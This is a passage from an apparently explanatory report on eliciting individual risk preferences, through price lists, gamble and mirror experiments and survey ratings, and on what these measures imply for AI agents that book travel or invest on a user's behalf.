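For each student, Belzil and Jagelka then estimated an r and the probability that the student put enough effort into a given row for the answer to reflect that r. Otherwise, they assumed the student was equally likely to choose either gamble. They let the probability of sufficient effort depend on the type of list, how many choices the student had already made, and how far apart the average payoffs of the two gambles were. They also let each student's r vary from row to row, since a person may be unsure of their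 own attitude to risk even when paying full attention.

On the simple lists, the median student put in enough effort almost every time. On the complex lists the figure was only about 60%, so the e = 0.4 of the worked example is realistic for a demanding task with real money at stake. Knowing whether a student's r was above or below the value at which the two gambles in a row are equally good explained 75% of the variation in choices on the simple lists, but only 21% on the complex ones. (The r came from the same choices that it then explained, which makes both figures somewhat flattering.)

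An analyst who ignored effort would have done no harm on the simple lists and a good deal on the complex ones:

| Type of list | Median r, effort ignored | Median r, effort included |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Complex | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Ignoring effort thus inflated the median estimate on the complex lists by about 50%. An even chance of $100 or $20 is worth about $51 for certain at an r of 0.60, but about $46 at 0.91. An agent that used the uncorrected figure would therefore choose a sure $50 over the gamble, even though its user slightly prefers the gamble. As the coin-flip formula predicts, the bias was largest for students who made many mistakes and whose own risk attitude should have led them to choose the riskier gamble in most rows.

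Difficulty had a much larger effect on effort than tiredness or stakes did. Moving from a complex list to a simple one made the median student 30% more likely to put in enough effort. Widening the gap between the average payoffs by one standard deviation raised that likelihood by 7%, and placing a choice one standard deviation later in the sequence lowered it by 2%. On the simple lists, neither stakes nor tiredness made any difference to the median student. Fifty-five choices are apparently not too many for a paid student if each one is easy to understand, which suggests that an agent's designers should worry more about how hard each question is than about whether to ask four or six. But the students were in a dedicated session, and someone in the middle of booking a flight may tire much sooner.

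People who are careless on one task also seem to be careless on others. Students who put more effort into the gambles scored higher on a numeracy test that had no consequences for them. One standard deviation more effort was associated with a test score 0.12 standard deviations higher, after controlling for personality, sex and self-rated skills. If this holds for adults, users who give an agent poor answers about gambles will often give poor answers to other demanding questions too.

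Choices that Belzil and Jagelka left out of their model give the estimates some support. The students had also made five picks, each of one gamble from six. The r estimated from the 55 other choices explained 17% of the variation in the r computed from these picks in the usual way, and 35% after the economists corrected the picks for predicted inattention. Part of this increase is built in, because the correction uses the same r that the result is then compared with. Students with lower estimated effort on the complex lists were also, as expected, less consistent across the five picks. This correlation between effort and inconsistency is modest (−0.21), but it doesn't have the same problem.

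A more basic difficulty is that nobody observed the students' true attitudes. The 0.60 is an estimate that assumes each student had one r and that answers which didn't fit it were mostly due to inattention. A student who chose carefully but by a rule that no r can describe would look inattentive, and most people choose by such a rule in Allais's example. Researchers also disagree about whether such answers come from the risk in a gamble or from its complexity. The comparison of the two designs does show that the same people, choosing for real money on the same occasion, gave much more erratic answers when the lists were harder to read.

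### Why an easier task may not be enough

Economists disagree about which preference tasks are simple, which makes it hard to pick an easier one for an overloaded user. Belzil and Jagelka treat Holt and Laury's list as the easy design because they compare it with a harder list, while others treat it as the hard one because they compare it with a single pick from a menu. An earlier experiment that Belzil and Jagelka cite gave the same people both the menu and the list. The list predicted their choices better overall, but its answers were noisier. For people with weak number skills, the menu predicted about as well with less noise, while for people who were better with numbers, the list's extra precision was worth the noise. An agent could choose between the two based on how comfortable its user is with numbers, but it would usually have to find that out first.

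People with weak number skills seem to have trouble when chances vary, so Andersson and colleagues kept every chance in their lists at 50–50 and varied only the prizes.

Hey, Morone and Schmidt, in *Noise and Bias in Eliciting Preferences*, distinguish two kinds of error. Bias is how far a method pushes the average answer from the truth, and noise is how widely individual answers scatter around that average. They estimated both for four methods: choosing between two gambles, and stating the most one would pay for a gamble, the least one would accept to give it up, or the sure sum that is equally good. The best method depends on which error is larger. A pension fund should care mainly about bias, whereas an agent with one user has to worry about noise too.

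Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, compare menus and lists. In May 2024, 97 economics students in Bari each did two tasks with pen and paper, one with a menu of five or six gambles and the other with a list of 10 or 20 rows. They made their choice, practised for 24 unpaid rounds, and then chose again. In each practice round, they rolled a 20-sided die and wrote down the result and what they would have won. The economists counted every wrong entry during practice as an error and used these errors as a sign of who had not understood the task. The experiment produced 169 usable sets of answers.

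On the lists, students who had made more practice errors made more safe choices at the end, even after the economists controlled for their first answers. Ten more errors went with about two-thirds of an extra safe choice. On the menus, errors made no difference. This supports the view that confusion distorts lists more than menus, but it doesn't fit the coin-flip account well. Random answers should have pushed the counts slightly down, because the average student made between 5 and 6 safe choices on the 10-row list and 11 on the 20-row list, both above the midpoint. Some confused students may instead have chosen the safer gamble because they knew they were confused. This is only a possibility, because the list result rests on just 81 sets of answers. If it is right, an agent that asks a confusing question may get an answer that reflects caution about the question rather than about the trip.

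The menus had a serious weakness, which was that students' first and final answers often differed. The correlation between them was 0.34 for one menu and 0.37 for the other, compared with 0.69 and 0.73 for the lists. A single slip or change of mind changes the whole result of a menu, which yields only one answer, while slips partly cancel out across a list's ten or twenty answers. Caferra and colleagues suggest instead that practice influenced the menu choices more, and their experiment can't rule this out because it had no group that repeated the tasks without practice. Either way, an agent that replaced a list with one easy pick would save its user some effort but get a less reliable measurement.

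### Correcting for the noise

Many economists would reply that an analyst can still use r by estimating the noise along with the preference and subtracting its effect. In the coin-flip example, an agent that knows e can do this by subtracting 5e from the count and dividing by 1−e. For e = 0.4, an average of 6.2 becomes (6.2 − 2) / 0.6 = 7, which is correct.

The correction works less well on one person's answers. A count of 8 becomes 10, and a count of 9 becomes 11.7, which is above the maximum of 10. Dividing by 0.6 removes the bias but raises the standard deviation of the random scatter from about 1.3 rows to 2.1. The agent also needs an accurate value of e. If it assumes 0.2 when the true value is 0.4, an average of 6.2 becomes only 6.5.

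Ten answers give little information about e. The last row of Holt and Laury's list, where both payments are certain, is meant to catch inattentive people, but someone who flips a coin in 40% of the rows has only a 20% chance of getting that row wrong. Switching back and forth is another sign of error, but it is rare in some groups, such as the 672 students in Zurich in data that Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues cite, of whom only 5.7% did it. A mistake in the row next to the switching point can't be detected, because the answers still look orderly.

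Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks*, describe what a proper correction requires. The lists should have different midpoints, so that errors push r up on some and down on others. Each person should make many choices. The analyst should also let the error rate vary from person to person, because a single rate corrects too little for careless people and too much for careful ones.

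They followed this advice with the two Danish lists, which gave them 20 choices from each of 1,396 people, including those who had chosen the same side throughout. Assuming one error rate for everybody, they estimated that people had about a 26% chance of choosing a gamble that was clearly worse for them, which is what flipping a coin in half the rows would produce. The chance of such an error fell with education and cognitive ability and rose with age. It was about ten percentage points higher for a person of 70 than for an otherwise similar person of 30.

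Using both lists together did not entirely remove the apparent link between cognitive ability and risk aversion. When Andersson and colleagues also let the error rate depend on personal characteristics, the remaining link was no longer statistically significant. They take this as evidence that balanced lists need to be combined with this kind of error modelling. That evidence is fairly thin, since the link had been only weakly significant before and the estimate shrank by only about a quarter. The case for using lists with different midpoints is much stronger, because changing the list reversed the sign of the correlation.

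A company that runs an agent for thousands of people could collect some of this. It could show different users lists with different midpoints, estimate how often people make mistakes, and check whether fast or late-night answers are worse. This would give a typical error rate for each kind of user, which is better than assuming that nobody makes mistakes. But the characteristics that predicted errors in Denmark were age, education and a puzzle score, and a person who wants a flight has little reason to supply those. Error rates from paid experiments also may not carry over to unpaid users. To estimate one person's error rate, the agent would need something like the 55 choices that the Canadian students made, and few people would answer that many questions about gambles for this purpose.

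Without such data, an agent that uses a price list can at least store a wider interval. Suppose it sees six safe choices and estimates that e is around 0.4. A user whose careful count is 6 would produce that total 31% of the time. The figure is 23% for a careful count of 5, 30% for 7 and 24% for 8. All four counts are plausible, and together they cover values of r from 0.15 to 1.37. Over that range, the sure sum that the user would find as good as an even chance of $100 or $20 falls from about $58 to $40.

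## Whether complicated gambles measure risk attitude at all

Estimating error rates and storing wider intervals make sense only if a user's careful answers would reveal her attitude to risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk from a set of gambles and keeping the rest of the task the same.

### Gambles and their mirrors

In one task, participants valued a set of 100 boxes, 10 containing $25 and 90 empty. In the gamble version, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random, which is a 10% chance of $25. In the version Oprea calls a mirror, they would receive the total contents of all the boxes divided by 100, which is $2.50 for certain. They gave their valuations on a price list, choosing between the boxes and sure sums that rose in steps of $1.

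A gamble has no single correct valuation, because someone who dislikes risk may reasonably value it below its average payoff. But a mirror does have one, and anyone who prefers more money to less should value this mirror at $2.50.

In the main version, 184 people recruited online valued 12 gambles and their 12 mirrors. For the gambles, they valued unlikely gains, on average, at more than the average payoff and likely gains at less. They would also pay more than the average loss to avoid an unlikely loss, and less than the average loss to avoid a likely one. The usual explanation for this familiar pattern is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, and they care more about losses than about equal gains.

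The pattern was 97% as strong with the mirrors as with the gambles, and the extra weight on losses was about 80% as strong. People who misvalued the mirrors more in this direction also tended to value the gambles further from their average payoffs, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of participants showed the pattern with gambles but not with mirrors.

Suppose a user values a 90% chance of $25 at $20 and a 10% chance of $25 at $5. The usual formula gives an r of 0.53 for the first answer and −0.43 for the second, so an agent would classify her as cautious or bold depending on which question it had asked. If she gives the same answers for the two mirrors, the formula returns the same values of r, even though the mirrors involve no risk.

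Oprea concludes that people find such sets hard to value and fall back on shortcuts, and that these shortcuts produce much of what economists interpret as a taste for risk. The arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since using 4 boxes instead of 100 changed little. He suggests that people avoid the effort of working out how the payoffs relate to what they want. He denies that people's valuations of gambles reliably reveal their attitudes to risk, not that they have such attitudes. Asking for the valuations in a different way changed the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did.

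### Whether participants understood the mirrors

In 2025, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analysed the data, and Simonsohn summarised their results on the blog Data Colada. Their main objection is that the experiment confused people. Participants had answered four multiple-choice questions about a practice gamble and four about its mirror. In the practice set, half the boxes contained $16 and the rest were empty. The gamble therefore has a 50% chance of paying $16, but the mirror has no chance of paying that amount because it always pays $8.

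Three-quarters of the participants got at least one question wrong. Among the remaining quarter, the median valuations of the mirrors were correct, while those of the gambles followed prospect theory.

Many participants also valued gambles inconsistently, such as by putting a higher value on a 10% chance of $25 than on a 90% chance of $25. According to Data Colada, 21% did so, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even among those who answered every comprehension question correctly, the figure was 12.4%, higher than the overall rate in any earlier study in the comparison.

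The critics think that some participants mistook the mirrors for gambles and that others answered carelessly. Careless answers, like answers chosen by coin flip, tend towards the middle of a price list. The correct value of the 10-box mirror is near the bottom of a scale that runs up to $25, so careless answers will usually overvalue it. They will usually undervalue the 90-box mirror, so carelessness alone can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts.

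A direct choice between $2.50 for sure and a 10% chance of $25 avoids this problem, because careless people would split evenly between the two. In Wu's experiment with choices of this kind, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with gambles, but not with mirrors. The result only partly supports prospect theory, since only half the participants took the 10% gamble.

### Means, medians and one user

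In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) looked at the same quarter of participants and found that their mean valuations of the mirrors still departed from the correct amounts in the direction of prospect theory. About three-quarters of all errors were in that direction. He argues that this bias is visible in the full distribution of answers but not in the median.

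Both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose ten people value the $2.50 mirror, six of them at exactly $2.50 and four at $10. The median is $2.50 and the mean is $5.50. Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, defends the median partly because only about 3% of people valued the 10-box mirror close to the mean. He would rather count how many people show the predicted behaviour, and that count is also more useful to an agent with one user. In the example, an agent that assumed the mean would be wrong about all ten people. It needs to know whether its user values the mirror at $2.50 or $10.

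The comprehension questions are a rough guide to who understood the task. Oprea points out that they were meant as training and that participants had to correct each wrong answer before continuing. The error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last, and only 10% of participants consistently answered as if a mirror were a gamble. Some of the excluded three-quarters had probably understood the task by the time it began. The inconsistent valuations are harder to dismiss, because people made them after the training. Oprea deferred a full answer on this point but noted that his results also hold in the group with the fewest inconsistent valuations.

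He also says that his argument never required people to value gambles and mirrors equally. It rests on the correlation between the two valuations, which stayed about as strong when he dropped everyone who had made a comprehension error. If the people who misvalue mirrors also depart furthest from the average payoffs of gambles, they may be using the same shortcuts for both. The critics attribute the correlation to careless answers, which would distort both kinds of valuation. Oprea replies that careless valuation is one of the shortcuts he wanted to measure. This disagreement is largely about whether to call carelessness a shortcut, and an agent that computed r from such answers would get a poor estimate either way. The substantive question is what happens when people do understand the options.

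### When people know there is no risk

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran several experiments on this question, with more than 4,000 participants in total. They call a choice improvable if someone who had the same information, knew exactly what the chooser wanted and made no errors would have chosen differently. They compared three ways of finding such choices: checking whether people understood the options, asking how confident they were, and looking for the same pattern in a task with a right answer, as Oprea had done.

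Their participants chose between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30. The sure amount was a dollar above the gamble's average payoff in half the choices and a dollar below it in the other half, so a risk-neutral person would take it 50% of the time. In the riskless versions, both options paid a guaranteed amount, but participants had to calculate one of the amounts. In the first design, that amount appeared as a formula, such as 0.9 × $30. In the second, which was closer to Oprea's, they had to average the amounts on 100 tickets.

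| Version | Took the sure amount over the gamble | Took the stated amount over the calculated one |
|---|---|---|
| First design | 76% | 64% |
| First design, after describing the payoffs | 74% | 55% |
| Second design | 78% | 60% |
| Second design, with a reminder that there was no risk | 76% | 53% |
| Second design, people with no comprehension errors | 81% | 49% |

The better people understood the riskless choices, the closer they came to 50%, but their caution about real gambles hardly changed. People who made no comprehension errors were slightly more cautious about gambles than the rest, but they should have been less cautious if low effort explained both the caution and the deviations from 50%. In the first design, people who made errors in the practice round were more likely to misread riskless choices later, despite being corrected. This counts against Oprea's view that training had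 removed most of the confusion.

For an agent's designers, this is the best evidence in the debate that a clear question can reveal a real dislike of risk. But it doesn't settle the dispute about valuations, because Bernheim and colleagues used choices between two options and did not test whether people treat unlikely gains differently from unlikely losses. Understanding the options also doesn't guarantee a good choice. In the riskless version of the first design, where the right answer was known, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had described the payoffs correctly. Bernheim and colleagues expect a check on understanding to miss more errors when the risk is real.

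Even a real dislike of risk may not fit a single r. Bernheim and colleagues cut the chances of both prizes to a fifth, so that, for example, a choice between a certain $26 and a 90% chance of $30 became a choice between a 20% chance of $26 and an 18% chance of $30. This change makes no difference to someone who maximises expected utility, but the share of people who chose the safer option fell by 15 percentage points among those who had described the payoffs correctly, and by only 8 points among those who had described them incorrectly. The result resembles Allais's example and suggests that removing confusion would not make people's choices fit the formula.

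### What an unsure answer means

An agent could also ask the user how sure she is of each choice and ignore the answers she doubts. Bernheim and colleagues advise against treating low confidence as a sign of error. When participants were unsure about a risky choice, half the time their main reason was that they couldn't know what their chosen option would pay. They gave the top rating to a reason that implied a possible mistake, such as misunderstanding the options, in only 22% of cases.

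Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, repeated this part of the study with 206 people and added a question about what that first reason meant. Where it was the main reason, 74% of the answers indicated that the uncertain payoff made it hard to tell which option was best. A user who says she is unsure may therefore not have worked out what she wants. Enke and Graeber suggest that odd choices between gambles may sometimes result from imperfect information about which option suits the person choosing, rather than from mistakes or unusual preferences.

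They also examined 948 choices between a sure payment and a gamble, each of which other researchers had given people five times in a row. People contradicted themselves more often when the gamble's payoffs were more spread out. So some of the difficulty seems to come from the risk itself, and a designer can't remove that part by improving the layout.

### Whether a bias can be a preference

The economist Peter Wakker raises a separate objection that would hold even if everyone had understood the mirrors. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), he accepts that riskless choices can show the same irrational pattern as gambles, but argues that the pattern is still just as much a feature of risk preferences. He compares this to humans, who share most of their genes with other apes and are still human. Kahneman and Tversky had derived prospect theory from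 general principles of perception, such as how people judge brightness or temperature, and did not regard the resulting choices as rational. On this view, prospect theory should lead one to expect the mirror results.

Whether gambles reveal true preferences depends largely on what "preference" means. Oprea reserves the word for rankings that reflect a person's welfare, whereas economists commonly mean revealed preferences. Wakker considers the claim that gambles don't reveal true preferences correct but old under Oprea's definition, and wrong under the common one.

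An agent's designers have to choose between these senses. Suppose insurance against a missed connection costs $5, and the user has a 10% chance of losing $25 without it. She might well buy it, although her average loss without it is only $2.50. An agent meant to predict her choices should expect her to buy, whatever the cause. If it is meant to choose well for her, it has to decide whether she wants to pay $2.50 extra for certainty or is giving a small probability too much weight. Wakker mentions a method that he and two colleagues published in 2001 for removing such biases from people's choices. It treats the biases as errors, so an agent that used it would have to assume that she doesn't want them to affect her choices.

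### What the agent should store

The same answers can also lead to different decisions depending on who is right about the mirrors. Suppose the user values both the 90% chance of $25 and its mirror at $20. The correct value of the mirror is $22.50, so if she understood it, difficulty alone lowered her valuation by $2.50. That fully explains why she valued the gamble at $2.50 below its average payoff, so her answers show no sign of risk aversion. If she mistook the mirror for a gamble, both answers may reflect a real dislike of risk, with an r of 0.53.

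Later, the agent has to choose for her between a sure $55 and an even chance of $100 or $20. If her r is 0.53, the gamble is worth about $52 to her, so the agent should take the $55. If her r is zero, the gamble is worth $60, and the agent should take it. Subtracting her error on the mirror from her valuation of the gamble would be a sensible correction in the first case but would erase her actual attitude to risk in the second. The agent would first have to ask her more questions about boxes to find out whether she had understood the mirror.

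If the critics are right, a better remedy is to replace the valuation task with a plain choice between a sure amount and a gamble, and to give the answer more weight. Oprea's account gives less reason to expect this to work, because even a user who knows a gamble's average payoff still has to work out how much the risk bothers her. The experiments by Bernheim and colleagues support trying the plain choice. Since their participants' caution varied with the probabilities, the agent should store the choice itself, as with the layovers, along with a value of r.

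## Starting from one coarse question about risk

Even a plain choice between a sure amount and a gamble requires the user to weigh money against probabilities. Clatterbuck and colleagues would begin with the general risk question, which mentions neither. People rate whether they are generally prepared to take risks or try to avoid them, on a scale from 0 (not at all willing to take risks) to 10 (very willing).

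Much of what economists know about this question comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large survey representative of German adults. In *Individual Risk Attitudes*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009) analysed its 2004 wave, which covered 22,019 people. Only 72 left the question blank. The average answer was 4.4 and the most common was 5, but people used the whole scale, and about 7% chose 0.

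### What the answers predict

Dohmen and colleagues asked another 450 German adults the question in their homes, to compare the ratings with choices involving real money. More than 20 minutes and 85 questions later, the same people filled in the 20-row list described earlier, choosing in each row between a €300 gamble and a sure payment that rose down the list. One in seven participants was paid according to their choices.

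People who rated themselves more willing to take risks required a larger sure payment to give up the gamble, by about €6 on average for each extra point on the scale. But people with the same rating differed far more than that, with a standard deviation of about €65, so the ratings account for only about 5% of the variation in choices. If one user answers 3 and another answers 7, an agent should expect the second to require about €24 more, but the order could easily be reversed. Some of the variation is noise in people's price-list choices, but the rating is still a poor substitute for a price list when an agent has to choose between gambles.

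The ratings also predicted people's everyday behaviour. The survey asked five more questions on the same scale, about driving, financial matters, sports and leisure, career and health. The table shows how many percentage points more common each behaviour was among people whose rating was one standard deviation higher (about 2.4 points on the general question), after adjusting for differences such as age, gender and income.

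| Behaviour | Share of the sample | General question | Question about the matching domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household owns stocks | 34% | 2.9 | 11.7 (financial matters) |
| Takes part in sports | 66% | 6.1 | 14.3 (sports and leisure) |
| Self-employed | 8% | 2.4 | 3.6 (career) |
| Smokes | 29% | 3.7 | 6.0 (health) |

The general question predicted all four behaviours, but the question about the matching domain predicted each one better. For stock ownership, the difference was fourfold. A question about one domain may not predict behaviour in another. Ratings for financial matters had no reliable connection with smoking, and the survey's hypothetical question about investing a €100,000 windfall predicted who owned stocks, but not who smoked or was self-employed.

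An agent that handles only investments should therefore ask about financial risks. An agent that books flights has no tested question to use, because the German survey did not ask about travel. The figures may also overstate how useful the domain questions are. A smoker may rate herself as willing to take health risks because she smokes, so an agent that already knew she smoked would learn little from her rating.

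People who gave a higher answer to one of the six questions tended to give higher answers to the others. The correlations between pairs of answers ranged from 0.46 to 0.61, and most were close to 0.5. Dohmen and colleagues then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of the six answers that captured the most variation between people. It explained about 60% of the variation, compared with the sixth or so it would have explained if the answers had been unrelated. They conclude that people probably have a general willingness to take risks, along with attitudes specific to each part of life. The specific attitudes matter as much to an agent as the general one, because a correlation of 0.5 means that the general answer accounts for only a quarter of the variation in, say, the financial answer.

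### How repeatable the answers are

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues) pooled 33 long-running studies that measured the same people's attitudes to risk more than once. The data cover 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of three types: self-rated willingness to take risks, reports of how often people do risky things such as drinking or smoking, and tasks that involve choosing between options with uncertain payoffs.

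The researchers correlated people's results on each measure with their results months or years later. A low correlation can mean that people have changed or that the measure is noisy, so the researchers fitted a model that separates the two. Reliability in their model is the share of the differences between people that is not random error, from 0 (all error) to 1 (no error).

| Type of measure | Reliability | Lowest domain | Highest domain |
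|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness | 0.61 | 0.52 (work) | 0.66 (recreation) |
| Reported frequency of risky acts | 0.60 | 0.18 (ethical conduct) | 0.91 (smoking) |
| Choice tasks | 0.25 | 0.21 (insurance) | 0.33 (investment) |

The choice tasks did badly even though most combined several choices and most self-ratings were a single question. If errors were independent across choice tasks, a person would have to complete about five tasks to match the reliability of one self-rating.

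A reliability of 0.61 is still modest for judging one person. Applied to the German answers, it means that a single rating typically differs by about 1.5 points from the average a person would give if an agent could ask her repeatedly in the same week. Unusually high answers are also more likely to be too high than too low. If a user answers 8, the best estimate of her average is about 6.6, because 39% of the distance between her answer and the population average of 4.4 is probably error.

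A rating can be reliable without being valid. Someone who likes to think of himself as daring may answer 8 every year and still buy all the insurance an airline offers.

### Why the measures disagree

In Bagaïni and colleagues' data, people who scored high on self-ratings of risk attitude were hardly more likely to score high on choice tasks, which suggests that the two don't measure the same attitude. The average correlation between two measures of risk attitude was 0.17. Two self-ratings correlated at 0.41 on average and two choice tasks at 0.20, but measures of different types correlated at only about 0.1 or less.

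Noise alone does not explain this. Two measures with reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 could still correlate at up to 0.39 if they captured the same thing. Differences in reliability also explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. The general risk question and a price list each measure much that the other does not, so an agent can't treat the question as a quick, easy version of the list.

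Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, had found the same gap in a single group of people who completed every measure. In Basel and Berlin, 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 spent a day completing 39 measures of the same three types. Self-ratings and choice tasks correlated at 0.06 on average, and the choice tasks correlated with each other only slightly more, at 0.08. When the researchers ranked everyone on each choice task and averaged the ranks, the result looked almost as if each task had ranked people at random.

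Yet Frey and colleagues found a general factor, which they call R by analogy with the general factor of intelligence. (It is unrelated to the risk parameter r.) R accounted for about a fifth of all the variation in the 39 measures. It appeared in the self-ratings and in reports of risky behaviour, but barely in the choice tasks. When 109 participants repeated the measures six months later, their R scores correlated at 0.85 with their first ones. The average correlation was 0.68 for single self-ratings and 0.46 for choice tasks. Since R combines many answers, an agent could probably get a steadier estimate from a few short ratings than from one.

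Frey and colleagues discuss one possible explanation, which is that people construct their preferences when asked about them. On this view, a person facing a price list of ten pairs of gambles has no stored attitude to them, so she works one out on the spot, influenced by the layout, the instructions and her mood. A different task provides different cues and so produces a different preference. But when she rates her willingness to take risks in general, she probably recalls typical episodes from her life, which stay much the same each time she is asked.

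If this is right, an agent that gave its user more price lists would only learn more about how she responds to price lists. It would do better to ask about a decision in the form she will face it, such as two itineraries on a screen. But this account can't fully explain risk attitudes, because it doesn't explain why R is so stable. Frey and colleagues suggest that people have a lasting general tendency and that choice tasks mostly measure reactions to a particular situation.

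The best evidence that self-ratings agree with each other for reasons beyond a shared format and a flattering self-image comes from the neighbouring field of impulsivity. There, other people's descriptions of a person correlate at about 0.5 with the person's own ratings but at only about 0.1 with behavioural tasks. Friends and relatives may share the person's illusions, but they see at least some of the person's behaviour.

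*Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* (Schneider and Sutter, 2026) offers a more specific reason why self-ratings and gambles may give different results. Its experiment with 658 adolescents indicates that survey questions often predict behaviour because the answers also reflect prudence and temperance. Prudent people prepare for uncertainty, for example by saving more when their income is insecure, and temperate people avoid adding one risk to another. In the usual formula, r determines both, so an agent that stored only r could not represent a user who dislikes gambles but never prepares for trouble.

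The most recent comparison across countries supports using both kinds of measure. In *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2025) repeated, with almost 2,000 people, the experiments that had validated the Global Preference Survey, a set of questions about risk and other economic preferences. Self-ratings were almost always among the best single questions for predicting what people did in the experiments. Hypothetical versions of the experiments predicted behaviour better still, as one would expect given how closely they resemble the real ones. But self-ratings and behaviour seemed to capture different aspects of a preference, and Kosfeld and colleagues doubt that either can simply replace the other.

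### From a number to an agent's behaviour

Clatterbuck and colleagues use the answer to sort users into five classes, each with a ready-made agent profile, rather than to calculate anything. To illustrate, they describe how early an agent with each profile would get its user to the airport for an international flight.

| Answer | Class | Arrival before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
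| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Default (average aversion) | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

A developer then has to label the agent's possible actions, from extremely safe to extremely risky, so that the agent can choose actions that fit each profile. Experts could assign the labels, or the developer could derive them from data. The researchers suggest, as one approach, having the agent consider a different part of the range of possible outcomes for each profile. For the most cautious profile, it might judge every action by its 5% quantile, the outcome that is worse than 95% of that action's possible outcomes.

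In the earlier example, the journey takes 14 or 16 hours with the long layover and 8 or 20 with the short one. Under the most cautious profile, the short layover counts as a 20-hour journey, so the long one is preferred unless the connection has a better than 95% chance of working. That threshold would be 75% for a profile based on the 25% quantile and 50% for one based on the median.

The method needs no utility formula, and a user could understand it if the agent explained it. But the agent can't tell from her answer of 2 whether she wants a 75% or a 90% chance of a smooth connection. The developer has to choose for everyone in the class, at least until the agent has feedback from actual trips.

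The answers are also too noisy for the class boundaries to matter as much as they do. If answers roughly follow a bell curve, a user who says 8 has a nearly even chance that her average answer, if she were asked repeatedly, would fall in a lower class. For a user who says 9, the best estimate of that average is about 7.2. The scheme would get her to the airport one hour before an international flight, although that estimate corresponds to two hours. A developer could reduce such errors by assigning the extreme profiles only to users who confirm that they want them, perhaps after seeing the arrival time.

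The middle risk class is the least useful. Close to half of the German respondents would fall into it, and the agent would behave the same for them as if it hadn't asked.

### What the five classes leave out

The first drawback of the coarse question is that it doesn't directly give r, the number the decision formula needs, though r can be estimated from the rating. Dohmen and colleagues compared people's ratings with their answers to the hypothetical investment question. They estimated that, for someone with no wealth, a rating of 0 corresponds to an r of about 2.9, and each additional point lowers r by about 0.38. A rating of 5 therefore gives an r of about 1.

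This conversion is too rough to be very useful. The class of ratings from 4 to 6 covers values of r from about 1.4 down to 0.6, so the sure amount worth as much as an even chance of $100 or $20 ranges from about $40 to $51. The estimate also describes the average person with a given rating, and individuals differ widely. Wealthier people have a higher r at the same rating, so the agent would also need to know the user's finances. An agent deciding between a sure $45 and this gamble would learn more by asking the user about that choice than by converting a rating of 5 into an r.

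People also use the scale differently. One traveller who answers 7 may be thinking of rock climbing and another of leaving home without an umbrella. Dohmen and colleagues point out that the answer may reflect beliefs as well as preferences, because the question states no odds. Someone who thinks connections almost never fail may call herself willing to take risks when she is only optimistic. If the agent knows that this connection fails 60% of the time, it should not book the short layover just because she answered 7. A follow-up question that states the odds would distinguish the optimist from the traveller who accepts the risk.

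Layout can affect answers to simple questions too. IZA World of Labor's *Measuring individual risk preferences* describes questionnaires as the financial industry's preferred method, and robo-advisors, which are automated investment services, typically base their recommendations on them. In *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, Yan and six colleagues tested whether the order of the answer options matters. They surveyed more than 3,000 experienced American investors and then ran an experiment with more than 10,000 investors at a leading Chinese robo-advisor. According to Zhang (2026), who discussed the study at a conference, reversing the order raised people's risk scores and made them more likely to be placed in a higher risk category.

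A company could vary the order of the options across users and measure the effect. It could also replace the list of described options with a scale from 0 to 10, but the robo-advisor study gives no reason to assume that people ignore which end of a scale comes first.

The most serious problem with asking one general question is that it misses differences between domains. Germans rated their willingness to take risks at 4.4 in general, but only 3.6 in their careers, 2.9 in driving and in health, and 2.4 in financial matters. The scheme treats 4 to 6 as average. If a user gives a typical general answer and the agent applies the default profile to her savings, the agent may take more risk than she would choose, depending on what the developer meant by average.

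Asking the question separately for each domain would help, but the developer would have to redraw the classes. An answer of 2 for financial matters is close to the German average, but it would count as additional risk aversion under the original boundaries. Clatterbuck and colleagues propose applying lessons about flights only to flights. This helps once the agent has feedback, but the first trip and the first investment still depend on the same general answer.

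### Population averages as a starting point

An agent could also start without any question, by assuming that its user is average. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss going further and adjusting the default to the user's demographic group. The German survey shows what this would involve. Other things being equal, women answered the general question about 0.6 points lower than men. Answers fell by about 0.35 points for every ten years of age and rose by about 0.3 points for every ten centimetres of height. People whose mother or father had passed the university entrance exam also rated themselves more willing to take risks. (Clatterbuck and colleagues report the effects of height and parental education in the wrong direction, so a developer who copied their summary would adjust the default the wrong way.)

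Using the survey's estimates for gender, age and height, an agent would predict an answer of about 5.6 for a 30-year-old man 180 centimetres tall, and about 3.1 for a 70-year-old woman 165 centimetres tall. Under the five-class scheme, he would arrive at the airport three hours before his flight and she would arrive four hours before hers. But roughly four in ten women of her age and height would have answered 4 or higher, and they would spend an extra hour at the airport because the agent based its prediction on other women's answers.

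This is one form of the objection that demographic defaults stereotype people instead of treating them as individuals. A second objection is that defaults can be unfair between groups. Any default will be wrong for some users, and if it is wrong more often for one group, that group is harmed more. In investing, women whom the agent wrongly assumed to be cautious could get lower returns for years. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that exposing someone to risks they don't want may be worse than protecting them from risks they would accept. That would justify a default more cautious than the average, although it could also lower returns for users who would have accepted more risk.

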